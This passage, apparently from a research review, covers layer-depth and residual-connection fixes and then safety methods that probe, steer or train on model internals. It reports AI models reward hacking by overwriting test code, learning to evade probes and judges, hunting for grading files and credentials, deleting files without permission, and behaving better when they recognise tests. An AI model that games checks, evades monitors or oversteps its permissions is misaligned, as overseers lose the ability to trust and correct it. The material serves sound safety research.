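*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests why many similar layers can be useful. It finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. Going from 40 layers to 80 would halve this part of the loss even if no layer did anything new. Removing one of those 80 layers would do almost no damage, as the ablations showed, but a model trained with half as many would be noticeably worse.

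On this reading, the model could gain from using its late layers differently, even though they aren't broken. The paper suggests looking for architectures that encourage layers to build on one another's results. Csordás and colleagues found some sign that this is possible. Small models they trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, and the effect was stronger in a looped model.

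### New residual connections

DeepSeek and Moonshot have changed the residual stream itself. *Hyper-connections*, an earlier idea, replace the single stream with several parallel ones. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams at layer $\ell$, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

$A_\ell$ combines the streams into an input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output across the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams. The mixing can make training unstable. If each layer enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be about 300 times as large after 60 layers.

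*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, prevents this by requiring the entries of $B_\ell$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. A product of such matrices has the same property, so stacking layers can't amplify the streams. DeepSeek's V4 models use the method (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Moonshot's design responds more directly to the complaint about depth. An ordinary residual stream is itself a fixed-size memory. It holds the sum of all earlier outputs, much as linear attention holds the sum of all earlier pairs. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argues that this sum dilutes each layer's contribution and buries early results. The remedy is the same as for recall, with attention over layers instead of tokens:

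$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{i\to\ell}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \frac{\exp\left(w_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w_\ell^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's initial vector, $v_i$ is the output of module $i$, and $w_\ell$ is a query the model learns for each module. RMSNorm rescales the vectors so that long ones don't get more weight just because of their length. To save memory, the version for large models groups modules into about eight blocks and attends to the sum of the outputs in each block.

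The Kimi Team compared several designs in models with 436 million active parameters.

| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer: fixed weights on all earlier outputs | 1.767 |
| Attention to the last eight outputs and the initial vector | 1.764 |
| mHC | 1.747 |
| Attention residuals with weights that ignore the input | 1.749 |
| Attention residuals in blocks | 1.746 |
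| Full attention residuals | 1.737 |

Access to distant layers clearly matters, since attention to only the last eight outputs hardly helped. It is less clear whether the weights must depend on the input. The Kimi Team takes DenseFormer's failure as evidence that they must, but attention residuals with fixed weights still achieved more than half of the full improvement.

Across five model sizes, the block version lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026. According to the fitted curves, an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match it. The hyperparameters suited the ordinary model, which makes the comparison conservative. In a larger test, with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active) and 1.4 trillion tokens, attention residuals did at least as well as the ordinary model on all 15 benchmarks. MMLU rose from 73.5% to 74.6%. The largest gain was on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond,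 from 36.9% to 44.4%, but this is only about 15 questions out of 198, from a single run of each model.

The Kimi Team trained models in 25 shapes, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, with equal computation and parameter counts. Attention residuals lowered the loss for every shape, and the best shape became deeper and narrower. If ordinary models fail to use their depth, a successful fix should make extra layers more useful relative to extra width, as attention residuals did here.

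Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, independently put the savings at 1.35 times for attention residuals and 1.30 times for mHC. Their own variant, which lets different parts of the vector attend to different layers, reached 1.58 times. The Kimi Team had tried something similar and found that it hurt, so whether this helps seems to depend on the setup.

Moonshot has since built attention residuals into Kimi K3. According to Raschka, they add about 4% more computation in training and 2% in use. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model makes about 2.5 times better use of scale than its predecessor, but this figure also includes the effects of Kimi Delta Attention, changes to the training data, and other changes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another developer's model that uses attention residuals.

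### Why recall was the better diagnosis

Both findings preceded fixes that work at large scale, but only the recall finding predicted which fix would work. One reason is that associative recall is a task that isolates the fault, and researchers can make it harder by adding key-value pairs until a design fails. The evidence for underused depth comes from measuring how much layers contribute and what happens when they are removed, and these measurements don't show what the model can't do.

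The theory is also stronger for recall than for depth. A fixed-size state limits how much a model can recall, and no amount of training can remove that limit, even if real models fail well before they reach it. The simple argument for depth is that the residual stream grows, so late layers have to write larger vectors to have the same influence. This makes it harder for late layers to have influence but doesn't prevent it, because training can give them larger weights.

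Both kinds of fix produce gains at matched computation, but the gains support the recall diagnosis more strongly than the depth diagnosis. Attention fixed recall when applied at repeated tokens but not at random ones. For depth, mHC and attention residuals achieve similar savings by different means, and DeepSeek's stated reason for mHC was to stabilize training, not to fix idle layers. LayerNorm Scaling, which follows most directly from the depth diagnosis, has the weakest record outside the paper that introduced it.

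A test for depth could use the same design as the one for recall. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers a small model needs grows linearly with the number of steps in a question. If attention residuals free up unused depth, a model that has them should answer questions with more steps than an ordinary model with the same number of layers can. Moonshot's gains on maths and science questions fit that prediction, but better recall of facts and better training in general would also raise scores on those benchmarks.

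## What the record implies for safety measures that act on internals

The fixes for recall and depth were meant to make models more capable. Safety researchers use many of the same methods to find and prevent harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks. Suppose a linear probe can distinguish a model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. A developer could *read* the probe's score to monitor the model in use or audit it before release. The developer could also *steer* the model away from the deceptive direction while it runs, or *train* it until its answers get low scores. These uses rely on different premises, so a finding can justify one without justifying the others.

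### What reading, steering and training require

Reading a model's internals relies mainly on the first premise, that the pattern is in the model and not produced by the instrument. A deception probe has to detect deception itself, not something that correlated with it in the training examples. The third premise doesn't matter, because a monitor doesn't change the model. A version of the fourth matters, because the monitor is useless if the model can deceive without producing the signal. The fifth also matters, because a monitor that reads only the model's text might do just as well. When a monitor fails, harmful cases get low scores, and developers will notice only if they have another way to identify those cases.

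Using steering as a permanent safeguard requires all five premises to hold. If steering fails, the behaviour may stay the same, change only on some inputs, or change while other abilities get worse. An auditor who steers a model briefly to test a hypothesis doesn't need the effect to survive retraining, but does need a placebo control, because any strong intervention can disturb a model.

Training also requires all five, and the fourth is the hardest to meet. A monitor or steering vector has to cope with the workarounds a model already has, such as self-repair, but training can create new ones, much as the layer normalisation added to SoLU models let spread-out features back in. A probe score that falls while the behaviour continues is the sign of failure.

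### Why safety needs a stricter test

A change that raises a maths score by five points is useful even if the model still gets many problems wrong. A safety measure often has to work in rare cases. If a model takes a harmful action in one task out of 10,000, a test with 100 tasks will miss it 99% of the time. More generally, when $n$ independent tests show no failures, the true failure rate could still be about $3/n$, because

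$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use.

Monitoring is also harder when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tasks. If 100 tasks in a million each involve a harmful action, the monitor would flag 90 of them along with about 50,000 harmless tasks, so only about one flag in 560 would be correct.

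A failed safety fix can also look like a success. If a fix for arithmetic fails, anyone can check that the answers are still wrong. But if a detector stops finding deception after a fix, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have started deceiving in ways the detector misses. To tell which, researchers need a measure that wasn't used to make the fix.

Training against a probe can shift a model towards deception that the probe misses, without the model intending it. Suppose a model deceives in two ways and a probe detects only one. Penalising the probe's score makes the detectable kind rarer, but if deception also earns reward, the undetected kind becomes more common.

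### Internal signals as monitors

Elaborate monitoring tools have not generally beaten simple ones, as Google DeepMind's team found with classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such features can be unreliable because the concepts an autoencoder learns depend on the text used to train it. In a case the paper cites, a feature for refusing requests, found in text formatted as chats, did not generalise to ordinary web text. A monitor built on that feature could fail without any visible error when the input format changes.

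Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes using sparse autoencoders to monitor a model during training. Researchers chose features related to concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended). They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with a harmless explanation, such as fiction about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones.

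In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it planned this. These cases show that the method can find real problems, but not how many it missed or how many a monitor that reads only the transcript would have caught.

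Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way but never used the features directly as a training signal. This reduces the pressure on models to evade the monitor but doesn't eliminate it, because developers who keep changing the training until the flags disappear are also selecting for models that don't trigger them.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

During an audit, a model may recognise that its safety is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it is mostly not a problem for ordinary benchmarks. Fortune (2025) reported that when Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low rate of deception.

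Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure the effect with steering. The researchers selected 14 directions that might represent the model recognizing a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token, and counted how often the model did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

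| Test | Mentions being tested | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In the first test, most directions produced misaligned actions between 0% and 5% of the time, and the 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because steering against ten random autoencoder features produced no misaligned actions. This placebo control is better than most in the steering literature, but the random features matched only the ten chosen features in length, not the four directions from prompt pairs. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled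 text.

The result supports the third premise, that changing these directions changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the directions do in an ordinary run. To study that, Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the features predicted which ones were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. Steering may also have done more than hide the test. In one example the model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes first, and Anthropic suggests that steering may have made it reason less well.

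The experiment shows that the model's original score of 0% depended partly on something that may be absent in real use. That is useful to learn from an audit, even if the steering doesn't work as a lasting fix. But we shouldn't read the 8–9% as the model's true rate of misconduct, or the original 0% as an act, because suppressing one direction is not the same as making the model believe that a situation is real.

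Anthropic continued to examine evaluation awareness in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering against this awareness made the model more cooperative with harmful requests, but that its rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier, unsteered models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, adds that the models don't always mention it when they suspect a test. A monitor that reads only the text would miss those cases, so access to internals provides information here that transcripts can't.

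### Persona vectors and preventative steering

*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to build one from a short description of the trait. An automated procedure generates responses with and without the trait, then computes the vector from them in the usual way, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can monitor how strongly a model's activations point along the vector, or subtract it from the activations to weaken the trait after training.

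Developers can also add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, which is called *preventative steering*. Suppose fitting some new data requires the activations to move three units towards flattery. If the developer adds two of those units, the weights have to learn only the remaining one. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model flatters users less than it would have without the steering.

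This reasoning holds only if the vector captures the change that the data would cause. If the data can also make the model flattering through another direction, the weights will still learn that part. A good test would compare the vector with a random one of the same length and measure flattery from the model's answers, because measuring it with the persona vector could miss the flattery that the method failed to prevent.

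Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that a trait vector's effect can be hard to predict from its name. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that point and let the model continue under steering. As expected, vectors for "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. But vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common.

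In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary methods instead, but strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model identified the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more likely, while stronger steering made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and the fact that it is wrong.

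A safeguard that subtracts every feature with an alarming label could remove part of what makes a model refuse. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a steering safeguard needs retesting whenever the model changes.

### Penalising what a probe detects

The most direct way to train on internals is to penalise a model when a probe flags its answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. In their main environment, the model earned 0.5 points for writing code that compiled and 3 more for passing a programming problem's tests, but it could also pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended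 with the model cheating this way.

With a penalty based on a probe, the model still cheated in most runs, and it ended up slightly worse at real programming than before training. Wong and colleagues separated two ways of evading the probe. They first ran the original model on the trained model's answers and scored its activations. If the probe misses the cheating there, the trained model has found a kind of cheating the probe never detected. They then scored the trained model's own activations on the same answers. A lower score than the original model's means training has changed the activations in a way that hides the cheating. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first found cheating that the probe missed, and its activations shifted only after cheating was already common.

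A rough calculation with their numbers explains why a fairly good probe isn't enough. The penalty is 3 points, so cheating that the probe catches at a rate $r$ earns on average

$$3.5 - 3r.$$

When cheating began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, for an average score of $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 = 1.55$ points. A false-alarm rate of 5% lowers this to 1.40. Cheating then scores higher on average whenever the probe catches less than 70% of it. A probe may catch 90% of the examples in its validation set, but if the model finds just one style of cheating that the probe catches only half the time, training will favour that style.

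Wong and colleagues confirmed that the *kind* of error matters. They simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their errors at random, leaving no pattern to exploit. These monitors did at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The accuracy developers usually report for a probe is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a penalty.

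The probe's effects also depend on how developers use it in training. Stronger penalties for flagged answers suppressed more cheating but caused larger shifts in the activations. At the strongest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them prevented the shift. A dropped answer doesn't change the weights, so it creates no incentive to disguise cheating. However, the model could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected.

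Checking the result with an independent monitor may not be enough either. When training penalised the verdicts of a language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These judges read text, not activations, but they evidently shared some weaknesses, and probes trained on similar data might share weaknesses too.

In a second environment, the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Using easier questions, lowering the threshold for flagging answers, and dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them allowed a probe to reduce this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a third environment, where the model could earn reward by inventing facts in biographies, the same changes reduced cheating by only 9 points. The probe there had caught 68% of the cases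 in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

### Updating the probe as the model changes

One response is to keep retraining the probe so that the model can't settle into a blind spot. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares this with a frozen probe. Its method changes the weights directly to push each token's activation $h_t$ to the safe side of the probe's boundary. For a single probe with score $z$, where positive means harmful, the loss over a set of tokens $\mathcal{T}$ is

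$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\left(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\right).$$

A token stops contributing once its score is below −1. A second term keeps the model close to the original on harmless requests.

With frozen probes, the activations crossed the probes' boundary and the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of cases in which Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with 16. The researchers chose which version of each model to report using the same 100 prompts they used to evaluate it, so these gains are probably somewhat optimistic, but they are too large for this selection to explain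 entirely.

Training against a probe can discourage a behavior without determining what the model does instead. After training against harmfulness, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled text. The honesty experiment did not have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

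The disrupted text resembles the output of a model trained with *circuit breakers*, a defence that Zou and others proposed in 2024. The training redirects the model's activations when they begin to represent harmful content and leaves harmless activations alone, so harmful output breaks down even if the model has not refused. Later tests showed that defences of this type are less robust to attacks designed against them than the first results suggested. Training against probes may also be less robust than it appears, because the attacks in the 2026 study were not designed to defeat its defence.

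#### Does the model remain readable?

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda defends such research but worries more about probes that developers regularly retrain than about frozen ones. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. But a model that has had to evade every new probe during training may end up with representations that no probe can read.

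That did not happen in the experiments with updated probes. Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 after training and 0.99 before.

This is encouraging, but the main test is easier than the one an auditor would face. It uses labelled examples from the same collection the researchers used to train and update the probes, so the activations come from the model *reading* those examples. A model could represent harmfulness in someone else's text and still have different activations when it produces harmful text of its own. To rule this out, researchers would have to collect the harmful or dishonest answers that the finished model still gives and test whether a new probe detects them.

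The training method also seems to matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, probes fared better when their scores determined which of two answers the model was trained to prefer. Adding the score as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning let the model partly evade the probes and did not beat simpler methods. These results may not carry over to deception, because toxicity is easy to recognise in the text itself.

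### Rewarding a model with a probe on a frozen copy

Another approach removes the incentive to shift the activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. One set of probes flags a claim that is probably false, and the model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. A second set scores the retraction or correction, and this score is the main part of the reward. During training, the second set reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the trained model gains nothing by changing its own activations unless the text changes too.

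The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, while 13 came from the corrections and 35 from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the monitor and inserted corrections but no training on probe scores, the original model's false claims fell by roughly 31%. More than half of the benefit therefore came from reading the probes during use rather than from training on their scores.

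Prasad and colleagues found that the second set of probes still worked after training, selecting good corrections as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, although they checked this with only one seed. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve its score by making fewer claims. The rewards cost about $3,800 to compute, and the researchers estimate that using a large language model with web search instead would have cost $344,000.

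They acknowledge that more training might eventually defeat the probes. A frozen copy prevents only one of the two kinds of evasion that Wong and colleagues describe, because the model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a similar reward to train a model that writes practice problems, describes a milder failure. A probe that classifies test examples accurately can still give nearly the same score to everything the current model produces, and the model then learns almost nothing from it.

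More importantly, training on probe scores has worked best where no other reward pulls the opposite way. In the programming experiment, cheating earned points, so the model had a strong incentive to find cheating that the probe would miss. Prasad and colleagues' training did not reward false claims, and the experiments with updated probes did not reward harmful answers. With reward hacking, or any deception that helps a model complete its task, another reward does pull the opposite way. Adding a reward for false claims to Prasad and colleagues' setup, and increasing it until the probes fail, would show how strong an opposing reward a frozen copy can withstand.

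Developers are adopting the method before anyone has run such a test. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reports that Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, has reproduced the method in its training platform, Silico. The title refers to a rule, favoured by some safety researchers, that developers should never train on the signals they use for oversight. The essay argues that training on one such signal can be a reasonable trade-off if other reliable ones remain, and that the real danger is training on all of them.

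A developer who follows this advice has to decide before training which probes and data to hold back. The held-back probes need to differ enough from the others that they don't miss the same things.

### Can internals provide assurance?

The case for relying on internals is that behavioural tests could miss a model's hidden aims. A model with such aims could behave well whenever it recognises a test, and so get the same results as a model without them. Barez and colleagues therefore regard safety training and adversarial testing as unreliable against *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. Lee and colleagues note more generally that two models can behave identically for very different internal reasons. The argument is that if behaviour can't distinguish the two models, only their internals can. Anthropic recommends making audits of internals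 a standard part of safety testing before release.

The word "only" goes too far, because a model that recognises today's tests may not recognise more realistic ones, and monitoring real use can reveal behaviour that tests don't. Anthropic also concludes this and treats its steering results as a strong reason to build more realistic tests.

Sceptics doubt that current tools are good enough to support safety measures that act on internals. Lee and colleagues object that intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and leaves it unclear which of several features is the real cause. They want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. Barez and colleagues have doubts about behavioural tests, but they also consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are adequate for the failures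 that matter most, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

Much of this disagreement is about what an audit is supposed to establish. Finding a problem takes only one good example, which researchers can then confirm by other means, as when the grading files turned up in the Mythos Preview transcript. But for an audit that finds nothing to provide assurance, researchers need to know how often the method misses real problems. They could estimate this by training models with known hidden aims and mixing them with ordinary models for auditors who don't know which is which. But the estimate would hold only for hidden aims that resemble the planted ones, and an aim that emerged because it escaped a probe during training might not resemble them.
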